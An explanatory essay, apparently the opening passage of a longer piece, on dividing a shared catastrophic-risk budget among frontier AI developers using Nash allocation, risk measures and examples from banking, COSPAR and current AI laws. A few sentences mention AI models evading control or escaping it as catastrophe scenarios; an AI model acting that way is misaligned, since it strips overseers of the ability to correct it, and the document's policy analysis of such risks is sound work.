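# Dividing a shared catastrophic-risk budget among AI developers by Nash allocation

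## The question, and the ideas from risk measurement and game theory it needs

A risk budget is an upper limit on the risk that one or more actors may create, and a regulator can divide it among them. Nash allocation is one rule for deciding how much each actor must do to keep the group within a shared budget. *Can Nash inform capital requirements?* (Ararat and Feinstein, 2025) proposed it for banks. Under the rule, each bank's capital requirement is as low as it can be, given what the other banks hold. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, would face the same problem if a government set one limit on the catastrophic risk they create together. No published work appears to apply the rule to them, so any attempt to do so has to start from the banking theory.

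Suppose a regulator limits the combined probability that five developers cause a catastrophe to at most 1 in 10,000 per year (the numbers are invented). An equal split would give each developer about 1 in 50,000. But the five differ in size, and what one does changes the risk from the others. For example, a developer that publishes a good monitoring method makes its competitors safer too. Precautions cost money and take time, so each developer wants the lightest requirement the regulator will accept and would like the others to take on more.

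The first question is whether a stable division exists, one at which no developer can cut its own requirement any further, and whether it is the only one. The second is whether the collective limit still holds once every developer has cut as far as it can, meaning that the combined outcome for society is acceptable.

This problem arose first in finance, because a bank's failure harms others and rules that check banks one by one can miss the risk to the system. In *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, Crockett (2000), then head of the Bank for International Settlements, disputed the dictum that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound". He noted that any single bank is right to tighten its lending in a recession, but if all banks do so, the economy gets worse and so do their loans. NYU Stern researchers compare a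 bank that manages only its own risk, ignoring its effect on the system, to a firm that pollutes. In *Measuring Systemic Risk*, Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues (2010) criticized the Basel rules, the international capital standards for banks, for limiting each institution's risk in isolation. Such rules may even make the problem worse. In Acharya's model in *A Theory of Systemic Risk and Design of Prudential Bank Regulation*, banks have limited liability and suffer when other banks fail, which leads them all to make similar investments. Capital rules based only on a bank's own risk can strengthen that tendency.

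*Measures of Systemic Risk* (Feinstein, Rudloff and Weber, 2015) describes the risk of a system by the set of all capital allocations that make its outcome acceptable. There are usually many such allocations, so a regulator still has to pick one.

### Capital, risk measures and acceptance sets

Capital here means whatever an actor must commit in advance to make its risk acceptable. For a bank this is money, and for an AI developer it might be money, insurance or safety effort.

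Write Y for an uncertain outcome, with gains counted as positive and losses as negative. The regulator first decides which outcomes it will accept without further capital. These form the acceptance set, written A. A risk measure, written ρ, then turns any outcome into an amount of capital:

ρ(Y) = the least m such that Y + m is in A.

Risk in this sense is the distance between a position and acceptance by the regulator, an idea that *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) credits to Artzner and co-authors. An outcome with ρ(Y) = 30 needs 30 more units of capital, and one with ρ(Y) = −10 has 10 to spare. Conversely, given ρ, the acceptance set consists of every outcome with ρ(Y) ≤ 0.

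Ararat and Feinstein require any risk measure ρ to meet three conditions. An outcome of exactly zero needs no capital. An outcome at least as good as another in every scenario needs no more capital than the other does. Adding m units of capital to an outcome Y lowers the requirement by exactly m, so ρ(Y + m) = ρ(Y) − m.

He, Kou and Peng (2022), in *Risk Measures*, accept that last property only where the number has a physical meaning. Their example is a clearing house, which stands between traders and collects deposits from them. A member who pays in m more dollars owes m fewer, so the property fits well because both amounts are in dollars. Applying it to hours of safety testing and lives lost would first require an exchange rate between them.

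None of this tells the regulator what to accept. That is a policy choice, and the amount of capital depends heavily on it.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Take an activity that causes a loss of 100 with probability 1% and otherwise no loss at all.

Value-at-risk is the loss an actor will not exceed at a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, the regulator accepts an outcome if the probability of a loss is no more than 5%. Here that probability is 1%, so the activity passes as it stands and its 95% value-at-risk is 0.

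Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, up to a chosen percentage such as 5%. *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination* (Föllmer and Weber, 2015) computes it by averaging value-at-risk over all levels up to the chosen one. In the example, the worst 5% of cases consist of one percentage point with a loss of 100 and four with a loss of 0. The average is (1 × 100 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 20, so the activity needs 20 units of capital.

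The exact definition of expected shortfall matters here because a catastrophe causes either no loss or a very large one. A common shortcut defines expected shortfall as the average loss given that the loss is at least the value-at-risk. In the example, the value-at-risk is 0 and every loss is at least 0, so the shortcut averages over all cases and gives 1. Requiring the loss to be strictly greater than the value-at-risk gives 100. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) compared such definitions. Most of them agree when losses vary smoothly but can differ when losses jump. The averaging version, which gives 20, is the one to use here.

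Changing the size and probability of the loss shows how the measures behave. The last column adds the strictest rule, under which the regulator tolerates no loss in any scenario.

| Loss and its probability | 95% value-at-risk | 5% expected shortfall | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with probability 1% | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 10,000 with probability 1% | 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 with probability 0.01% | 0 | 20 | 10,000 |

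Value-at-risk stays at zero even when the loss increases a hundredfold. Föllmer and Weber make the general criticism that value-at-risk can fail to reflect large losses beyond its threshold. This is a serious defect for a catastrophic-risk budget, because nearly everything of interest lies beyond that threshold.

Expected shortfall does better, though the last row shows a limit that He and colleagues also point out. Expected shortfall gives the same figure for a loss that is a hundred times larger and a hundred times less likely. A regulator that thinks 10,000 deaths at once are worse than a hundred separate disasters with 100 deaths each would have to build that judgement into how it counts losses. Even so, Wang and Zitikis (2020) call expected shortfall currently the most important risk measure in banking practice.

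### Coherence

Value-at-risk has another fault, which matters for shared budgets. Suppose two developers each have an independent 4% chance of causing a loss of 100. Each has a value-at-risk of 0, so each passes the 95% test alone and needs no capital. But the chance that at least one of them causes a loss is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so together they fail the test, with a combined value-at-risk of 100. A regulator who assessed them separately would approve both, even though their combined risk is above the limit.

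Expected shortfall cannot produce this result. In the same example, it is 80 for each developer, or 160 in total, but only about 103 for the combined outcome.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that rule the fault out, and called a measure with all of them coherent. Two are already on the table: better outcomes need no more capital, and a unit of capital lowers the requirement by a unit. The other two are

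- scaling: ρ(λY) = λρ(Y) for every λ > 0, so that doubling an outcome doubles the capital it needs;
- subadditivity: ρ(Y₁ + Y₂) ≤ ρ(Y₁) + ρ(Y₂), so that two outcomes together need no more capital than they need separately.

If two outcomes are acceptable, ρ(Y₁) and ρ(Y₂) are both at most zero. By subadditivity, ρ(Y₁ + Y₂) is then at most zero too, so the sum is acceptable. Many texts, including Ararat and Feinstein's, replace subadditivity with convexity, which means that a weighted average of two outcomes needs no more capital than the same weighted average of their capital requirements. Given scaling, the two conditions are equivalent.

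Both scaling and subadditivity are open to dispute. Under scaling, an acceptable outcome stays acceptable however large it grows, which Föllmer and Weber find questionable even in finance. For AI, it would mean that a developer with an acceptable outcome could multiply its operations and capital by a thousand and the outcome would still be acceptable. That seems wrong if society could recover from a harm but not from one a thousand times larger.

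He and colleagues criticize subadditivity, which rests on the idea that pooling risks does not add risk. Pooling can fail to help when extreme losses are so common that the average loss is infinite. Merging can also let one unit's losses spread to the rest. They argue that if Barings Bank had set up its Singapore unit as a separate institution, that unit's bankruptcy in 1995 would not have bankrupted the whole bank. They prefer the median of the worst cases to the mean, partly because a few extreme data points can change the mean a lot. The median seems poorly suited to catastrophes, at least at the 5% level. In the example of a 1% chance of losing 100, four-fifths of the worst 5% of cases involve no loss, so the median is 0 and does not reflect the catastrophe.

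Ararat and Feinstein's main results assume a coherent measure. Expected shortfall qualifies and value-at-risk does not.

### Best response, Nash equilibrium and fixed point

The rest of the theory comes from games in which the players do not make binding agreements. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) assumed that each player acts independently, without collaborating or communicating with the others. A best response is a player's best choice given what the others have chosen. A Nash equilibrium is a list of choices, one per player, in which each choice is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

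Here is an invented example. Developers A and B must each reach a safety level of 60. A unit of a developer's own spending raises its level by one. A unit of the other's spending raises it by a half, because some safety work spills over. Each wants to spend as little as possible. Write a and b for what they spend. The best responses are

a = 60 − b/2 and b = 60 − a/2.

If B spends 20, A does best to spend 50. But then B needs only 35, so 50 and 20 is not an equilibrium. Both equations hold at once only when a = b = 40, where each developer gets 40 from its own spending and 20 from the other's. If either cut to 39, it would fall short.

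The two best responses also define a mapping that takes one pair of spending levels and returns another. Given 60 and 60, it returns 30 and 30, since each developer responds to the other's high spending by spending less. Applying the mapping repeatedly from there gives 45 and 45, then 37.5 and 37.5, then 41.25 and 41.25. Given 40 and 40, it returns 40 and 40, so this pair is a fixed point, meaning a point that the mapping leaves unchanged. The fixed points of the best-response mapping are exactly the equilibria.

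This translation is useful because mathematicians know many conditions under which fixed points exist. Brouwer's theorem says that a continuous mapping from a suitable region, such as a solid box, into itself has at least one fixed point. Nash used it to prove that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may choose among their options at random. Banach's theorem requires more of the mapping, which must always bring points closer together by at least some fixed proportion. There is then exactly one fixed point, and repeating the mapping leads to it from any start. In the example, the distance from 40 halves every round, so Banach's theorem applies.

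The equilibrium can easily stop being unique. Suppose each developer benefits as much from a unit of the other's spending as from a unit of its own. The best responses become a = 60 − b and b = 60 − a, which are the same equation, so every split of 60 is an equilibrium, including 60 and 0, 30 and 30, and 10 and 50. The theory no longer determines a single division, and each developer has a strong incentive to hold out for the one in which it spends nothing.

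An equilibrium also doesn't have to be good for the players. In one of Nash's small games, two players each have two options. If both take the first option, each gets 1. If one switches to the second option while the other stays, the switcher gets 10 and the other loses 10. If both switch, each loses 1. Each player does better by switching, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the one in which both lose. With AI developers, much of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people outside the game, whose losses aren't part of any developer's payoff unless a regulator adds them.

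## Risk budgets for one AI developer and for several

A regulator can divide a shared risk budget only if one exists, but so far the limits on catastrophic risk in AI policy apply to one developer at a time, and often to one model. These limits also go by several names, which mean different things.

### Tolerance, threshold and budget

A risk tolerance is the level of risk someone will accept, usually stated as a harm, a probability and a period, such as a 1% chance per year of $500 million in damage. A threshold is a measured value at which a rule requires action, such as a test score above which a company must add safeguards. A speed limit works like a threshold, because one driver's speed doesn't reduce the speed allowed to others. A tolerance becomes a risk budget when actors can divide it and use it up, as boats do with a shared fishing quota, where every fish one boat catches leaves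 fewer for the rest.

AI companies began with thresholds. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguished them by what they measure. A compute threshold is a number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places stricter duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself.

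Of these, only a risk threshold is defined by what society cares about, but it is the hardest to check. There are few past incidents to learn from, and little is known about why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues therefore advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also warned that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low estimates of risk.

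*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could turn a risk tolerance into measurable thresholds. After setting the tolerance, the developer works through scenarios that lead from a model's capability to a harm and asks experts to estimate the probability of each step. It uses these estimates to derive pairs of thresholds, one for a sign of danger and one for the strength of the safeguards. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, needs security of level 3 on a published scale to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% per year. Any two of the tolerance, the score and the security level determine the third. A developer that can't reach the required level has to stop development until it can.

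The same tolerance can serve as a budget. Campos and colleagues let a developer "spend" risk on different capabilities until it reaches the tolerance, so a company that wants better coding might give a larger part of its budget to cyberattacks. In an invented example, a developer with a budget of 1% per year allots 0.6 percentage points to cyberattacks, 0.3 to biological weapons and 0.1 to loss of control. If a better coding model needs 0.7 for cyberattacks, the company has to cut 0.1 from the other risks, perhaps by making the model refuse more questions about biology. That may be a hard decision, but a single management makes it and bears the consequences, because it can't leave the cuts to a competitor.

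Budgets can also divide the risk of a single system. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define a system's risk R as its expected harm: multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. They attribute parts of R to the system's datasets, hardware and models, give each part a budget, and require that

R ≤ B, where B = B(data) + B(hardware) + B(models).

Banerjee and Raju want each part to stay within an acceptable limit, but their formal requirement limits only the sum. With budgets of 2, 1 and 3, a system whose parts contribute 3, 0.5 and 2 would pass, since 5.5 is less than 6, even though its data exceed their own budget. They use the split as a practical tool and don't claim that the parts are independent. They note that one could add further components, including one for interactions among several AI systems, but their current budgets are for a single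 system.

Expected harm is convenient for sharing a budget because, if harms add, the expected harm of several systems together is the sum of their separate expected harms, whether or not they fail at the same time. But it is a weak guard against catastrophe, because a 1% chance of losing 100 counts the same as a certain loss of 1. Expected shortfall is higher for the 1% chance of losing 100, since it averages only the worst outcomes.

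Regulators have also merged separate limits into one. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rules for rocket launches used to set a limit of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. To simplify licensing, regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, roughly the sum of the old ones. A launch company can now accept a little more risk from debris if it has less from toxic gas. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, in general, a threshold should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios. By the same arithmetic, it should also be stricter when it covers fewer developers.

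### Why separate budgets do not limit the total

Suppose five developers each accept a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and these catastrophes are independent. The chance that none of them causes one in a given year is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so the chance of at least one is about 4.9%. Society therefore faces nearly five times the risk that each developer accepts, even though every developer stays within its limit. The gap widens with more developers and more years.

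| Developers, each at 1% per year | At least one catastrophe in one year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 63.4% |

To keep the combined chance at 1% per year, each of the five developers would have to stay at about 0.2%. If a sixth entered the market, each share would fall to about 0.17%, and the original five would have to take more precautions because of a company they don't control. Separate limits hide this conflict because the newcomer gets its own 1%.

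Developers' failures are probably not independent, because developers train their models in similar ways and one undiscovered flaw could cause several failures at once. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of failure per year. If all five always fail in the same years, the chance that at least one fails in a given year is 1%. If no two ever fail in the same year, it is 5%. Every other pattern gives a chance between these two. A regulator can therefore guarantee a cap on the combined chance, without knowing how the failures are related, by giving developers shares that add up to the cap. For example, five shares of 0.2% keep the combined chance at or below 1%.

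This guarantee can fail when harm depends on more than one company's model. For example, an attacker might need one company's model to plan an attack and another's to write the code. If each company counts only the harm its own model could cause alone, neither counts this attack, and the true total risk can exceed the sum of the shares. A shared budget therefore needs a rule for assigning responsibility for joint harm.

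Other dangerous industries mostly limit risk per unit of activity and set no cap on the total. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to once per 114,155 plane-years. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under limits like these, accidents double if flights double at the same failure rate, and no airline has to fly less because another flies more.

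Society can tolerate such rates as long as it can recover from any single accident. The case for them is much weaker if one accident could kill a large part of humanity. The relevant risk is then the chance that anyone causes such an accident, which depends on how many developers there are and how much each of them does.

Campos and colleagues come close to addressing the collective question when they define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They would prefer regulators to set it through a democratic process. But their framework sets a budget for one developer. One of their examples is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the limit covers every such model on the market, it has to be divided among the developers. If five developers each use the full 10% and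 their risks are independent, the combined chance is about 41% per year. Until regulators act, Campos and colleagues want each company to set and publish its own tolerance, which would make the individual limits visible without making anyone responsible for the total.

No one seems to have published a proposal for a catastrophic-risk budget shared by several AI developers. Anyone who wrote one would also have to decide what to limit. A cap on probability alone is easy to explain, but it works like value-at-risk, which lacks the coherence that Ararat and Feinstein's main results assume.

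### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

Many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, the difference it makes to risk compared with a baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies choose very different baselines. Some compare a model with human performance or an earlier state of the world, while others compare it with their own previous model or competitors' models.

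Considering marginal risk makes sense for a single decision about a single model. If anyone can already get the same dangerous help elsewhere, withholding one more model protects nobody. European transport rules similarly require that a new system introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

A limit on the risk each model adds may not limit the total risk if the baseline rises with each release. Suppose a developer may release any model that adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, measured against the models already on the market (again, the numbers are invented). Starting from 1%, twenty such releases could raise the chance to 5%, and all of them would comply with the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the absolute risk rises across all developers without anyone detecting it. They think companies make it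 worse when they measure themselves against their competitors, because each comparison looks reassuring.

Developers' marginal risks may not add up to the total risk, even when the baseline is fixed. Suppose terrorists have a 1% chance of success if they can get at least one of two equally capable models, and no chance otherwise. If both models are available, withdrawing only one doesn't change the risk, so each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, while the total risk is 1%. If the terrorists instead need both models for that 1% chance, withdrawing either one removes the whole risk. Each developer's marginal risk is then 1%, and the two figures add up to twice the total. A regulator who summed the developers' figures would underestimate the total risk in the first case and overestimate it in the second.

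Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure risk so that the figures are comparable and show how risk accumulates across the whole industry. They class this as a shortcoming in implementation, their category for problems where experts already broadly agree on what to do. That classification looks optimistic, because the companies measure risk against different baselines, so their figures don't represent a common quantity that can be added.

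Combining risks is hard even within one company. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers' safety frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one by one, and often leave out how to combine them. Economic damage from cyberattacks, deaths from a biological weapon and violations of privacy have no obvious common unit. It isn't settled whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, or whether a large enough reduction in another risk could make up for it. A regulator who wanted to divide a risk budget among five developers would first need a way to total each developer's risks.

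### What current laws and company policies limit

None of the main laws or company frameworks sets a limit on the combined risk from all developers. The closest things in the United States to a law on catastrophic AI risk are *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

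The two laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The words "materially contribute" are useful for a shared budget because an attack that needed two companies' models would seem to count as a risk for both, so neither could leave it out.

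Neither law sets a maximum for this risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes their own thresholds and safeguards. In New York, a developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both legislatures declared that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the laws' duties apply to each developer separately.

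The laws contain no clause that lets a developer relax because a rival has done so, but a developer hardly needs one, since it writes its own thresholds and can change them. If the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The laws are stricter than many companies' use of marginal risk in one respect. They exclude the risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, such as in a textbook, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model these developers build. Information available only from a competitor's chatbot therefore doesn't qualify for the exclusion.

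Large developers must also send a state office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they arrange another schedule. The same office receives summaries from several rivals, which is a first step toward estimating their total risk. But the developers need not use common units, and the public reports that the offices must produce combine past incidents, not estimates of risk. Developers do share the cost of administering the RAISE Act, with each paying a pro rata share.

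In Europe, companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, drawn up by working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, commits each signatory to keeping the "systemic risks stemming from their models" acceptable, by criteria that the signatory itself describes and justifies. If a risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Commitment 4, as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, ties the result to the decision whether to go on developing or selling the model. Each company answers only for its own models, although the word "systemic" may suggest a limit on all developers together, as it would in banking.

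The Code does mention other companies, mainly as sources of information. A signatory may study the capabilities of other models on the market, forecast its own progress together with other providers, and share testing methods. It may have to review its framework after an incident with a similar model. However, Ziosi and colleagues note that the Code also allows qualitative estimates of risk, such as "moderate" or "critical". A regulator can't add these estimates across companies to get a total risk.

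Under the Code's clause on comparing models, a company need not publish summaries of its framework and model reports for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a company that trains three models at once, shows that the most capable is safe, and applies similar safeguards to another. In that example, the clause saves the company from repeating work on its own models. It does not allow a company to lower a standard because a rival has lowered one.

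Companies have been more open about rivals in their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) compares how eight companies set a risk tolerance and lists frameworks from five of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Companies still usually rely on capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues found that some companies stop a release when a model reaches a threshold, while others set a series of thresholds that require increasingly strong safeguards. The Code requires a safety margin for errors in a company's own tests, but companies often leave it out.

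Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI had to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, had a similar provision. If a competitor passed a dangerous capability level without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that this would add little to the existing risk. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Both provisions rely on marginal risk, with a competitor's model as the baseline.

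In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in November, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A company that won't promise to pause alone in effect makes its restraint depend on what other developers do.

Such dependence works against a shared budget. In the earlier example of two developers whose safety spending spills over, a cut by one forced the other to spend more, whereas a developer that relaxes when its rival relaxes spends less. If each matched the other's spending, 60 and 60 would be an equilibrium, but so would 10 and 10, or 0 and 0. Campos and colleagues' framework seems to call for the opposite response, since under it, developers are supposed to watch for rising danger outside the company, such as growing use of language models in cybercrime, and still keep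 total risk within the tolerance.

### A probability budget that rivals did share

Rivals have shared a budget for the probability of an irreversible harm at least once, in space exploration. In the 1960s scientists worried that microbes on a spacecraft could multiply on Mars and ruin the search for life there. In 1969 the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating a planet of biological interest during the period of its exploration. The limit covered all countries' missions combined.

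The budget then had to be divided between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. *When Biospheres Collide* (2011), Michael Meltzer's history for NASA, describes the division. The shares were as follows.

| Country | Share of the probability budget |
|---|---|
| United States | 4.4 in 10,000 |
| Soviet Union | 4.4 in 10,000 |
| All other countries | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| Total | 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000 |

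Because the shares add up to the limit, the total risk would stay within it if everyone kept to their share, no matter how the failures of different missions were related.

NASA divided the American share of the probability that COSPAR had set for the whole planet among its planned missions. Engineers on each mission then divided their part among the ways a spacecraft could bring microbes to the surface, such as a lander carrying surviving microbes or an orbiter crashing by accident. For each way, they multiplied the number of microbes on the spacecraft by the chance that a microbe would survive the journey and the chance that it would then grow. If the result was too high, they could sterilize the spacecraft with heat or choose a flight path less likely to end in a crash.

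One objection was that American strictness would be wasted if the Soviet Union exceeded its share of the risk limit, because Mars would be just as contaminated whichever country was responsible. If Soviet missions had carried a risk of 1 in 100 (an invented figure), the total risk would have been at least ten times the limit, even if American spacecraft had carried no microbes.

One side's efforts were not necessarily wasted, even though the objection is right that they could not have kept the world within the limit. If the Soviet risk was 1 in 100 and the two risks were independent, eliminating the American risk of 4.4 in 10,000 would still have lowered the total by almost 4.4 in 10,000, practically as much as if the Soviet missions had carried no risk. American precautions would have lost most of their value only if Soviet contamination had been close to certain.

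If each AI company's model could cause a catastrophe by itself, for example by escaping control, a rival's carelessness hardly reduces the value of a company's own precautions, so it is a weak reason to relax them. The argument for relaxing is stronger for misuse, because an attacker who can't use one model may switch to another.

COSPAR replaced the scheme in 1984 with categories based on the type of mission and its destination. The main difficulty with the old scheme was that nobody knew how likely a microbe from Earth was to grow on Mars. Experts' estimates differed by many orders of magnitude, and they fell sharply after the Viking landers found a hostile surface in 1976. If the estimate drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, a mission can carry a thousand times as many microbes and stay within the same budget. Under the new system, a lander bound for Mars had to meet stricter cleanliness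 standards than a spacecraft that only flew past, and engineers could check those standards without first agreeing on the probability of growth.

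## Measuring a system's risk and dividing it without competition

COSPAR could divide its budget by addition because it limited a single probability. A bank regulator has a harder task because one bank's capital also changes what the others lose, so the same total can be safe or unsafe depending on which banks hold it. The theory of systemic risk measures therefore has two steps. The first is to find every list of capital requirements that makes the whole system acceptable, and the second is to choose one of these lists. Several rules for choosing involve no competition between the banks. Each rests on a different idea of fairness and fails in cases that matter for catastrophes.

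### The set of acceptable lists

An aggregation function, written Λ, combines the outcomes and capital of all actors into one outcome for society. If x lists each actor's gain or loss in a scenario and m lists each actor's capital, society's outcome is Λ(x, m). Ararat and Feinstein require that Λ never falls when an actor's outcome improves or its capital rises. They add two technical conditions, one on jumps in Λ and one on the combinations of outcomes and capital for which Λ has a value.

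Write X for the actors' uncertain outcomes. The systemic risk measure is the set

R(X) = all lists m for which Λ(X, m) is acceptable.

The regulator uses an acceptance set as before, but applies it once, to the outcome for society. With a single actor and Λ(x, m) = x + m, R(X) contains every amount from ρ(X) upward, so the obvious requirement is the lowest amount, ρ(X). With several actors, there is usually no lowest list of amounts, because one actor can hold less if another holds more.

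The choice of Λ is a judgement about which harms count. The simplest formula adds up all gains and losses, so one actor's profit offsets another's loss. This suits the departments of a single bank but not AI companies, because one company's profits do not compensate another's victims. A second formula adds up only the losses. A third makes large losses count more than proportionally, so one loss of 100 is worse than ten losses of 10. Feinstein and colleagues note that the third kind of formula would reward companies for splitting themselves into smaller units.

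### Adding capital before or after the losses

Systemic risk measures also differ in when the capital enters the calculation. Let Λ₀(x) be a formula that combines outcomes alone. Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi (2013) combined everyone's outcomes first and added capital afterwards, and Kromer, Overbeck and Zilch (2016) extended their method to more general risk measures. This is aggregate-then-allocate:

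Λ(x, m) = Λ₀(x) + m₁ + … + m_N.

Only the sum of the capital appears in the formula, so R(X) contains every list whose total is at least ρ(Λ₀(X)).

Feinstein and colleagues give each actor its capital first and combine the results. This is allocate-then-aggregate:

Λ(x, m) = Λ₀(x + m).

Here the capital changes each actor's outcome before anything is combined, so it matters who holds it.

An invented example shows the difference. In a bad year, developer A causes damage of 60 and developer B causes damage of 40. Neither causes damage in other years. The regulator tolerates up to 20 of uncovered damage in total and applies the worst-case rule, so Λ₀, which is 20 minus the uncovered damage, must not be negative in any year. Developer A holds capital a and developer B holds capital b.

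Under aggregate-then-allocate, Λ₀ in the bad year is 20 − 100 = −80. The developers need 80 in total, and any split is acceptable, including 80 from A and nothing from B.

Under allocate-then-aggregate, A's capital covers only A's damage and B's covers only B's. If A holds 80 and B holds nothing, B's 40 of damage stays uncovered, which is twice what the regulator tolerates. The acceptable lists are those with

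a ≥ 40, b ≥ 20 and a + b ≥ 80.

Of these lists, the ones that require the least total capital lie on the line from (60, 20) to (40, 40). A can replace B's capital with its own one for one, but only between these endpoints. So the first method gives a total without determining how to split it, while the second gives a set of lists that excludes the most lopsided splits.

If the two disasters never happen in the same year, the worst year has damage of 60, so aggregate-then-allocate requires only 40 in total. Allocate-then-aggregate requires at least 40 from A and 20 from B, or at least 60 in total, because A's money can't be used in B's bad year.

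A rescue fund could lower this to 40 again. Biagini, Fouque and colleagues (2019) studied systems in which everyone pays into a common fund and the regulator divides it after seeing the losses:

Λ(x, m) is the highest value of Λ₀(x + y) over all transfers y with y₁ + … + y_N ≤ m₁ + … + m_N.

Ararat and Feinstein describe a version in which no actor's position may fall below a fixed floor. In the example, a fund of 40 can pay 40 towards A's damage in one year or 20 towards B's in another, and either payment is enough. The formula sets the size of the fund, but a regulator still has to decide who pays into it.

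Feinstein and colleagues interpret aggregate-then-allocate as the cost of a bail-out after a crisis, and allocate-then-aggregate as a requirement that can prevent one. The distinction seems even more important if capital includes safety effort, because the hours A spent testing its own model can't be transferred to B's model after it has failed, whereas money in a fund can go wherever the damage occurs.

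Allocating capital before losses occur can require more or less capital than allocating it afterward, depending on the formula used to combine the losses. Feinstein and colleagues simulated 100 banks in two groups of 50, where each bank had a 25% chance of a loss and could lose at most 1. With a formula that added up the losses, allocating first required slightly more capital, because some of it went to banks that turned out not to need it. With a formula that penalized large losses exponentially, allocating first required much less, because capital already in place kept the losses small. For both formulas, once one group's capital fell below a certain level, adding capital to the other group could not make up for it.

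All these methods require information about what each actor would lose in the same scenario, which the actors may not want to reveal. Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, consider it unsuitable to aggregate outcomes first when the actors' information is proprietary. They prefer to measure each actor's risk separately and combine only the resulting numbers, an approach they tried on a disaster relief problem. But those numbers don't show whether the actors' large losses would happen together. In the example above, A's and B's separate risks are 60 and 40 whether or not their bad years coincide.

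### The least total

The most direct way to pick a list is to choose the one that costs least. If the regulator assigns a price wᵢ to each unit of actor i's capital, it minimizes

w₁m₁ + … + w_N m_N over all lists m in R(X).

With equal prices, this is the least total capital. Clearing houses compete for members, and each member pays into a common default fund. According to *Multivariate Shortfall Risk Allocation and Systemic Risk* (Armenti, Crépey and colleagues, 2015), clearing houses therefore look for the cheapest acceptable set of contributions.

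The rule treats a division as fair if it wastes nothing, and more than one division often qualifies. In the example where both developers cause damage in the same year, every list from (60, 20) to (40, 40) adds up to 80. If A's capital has a price of 2 and B's a price of 1, the cheapest list is (40, 40). If the prices are swapped, it is (60, 20). The regulator's choice of prices then determines how much capital each developer must hold, and the minimization adds little. Feinstein and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign low prices to the capital of banks with volatile assets, so that the rule gives them higher requirements.

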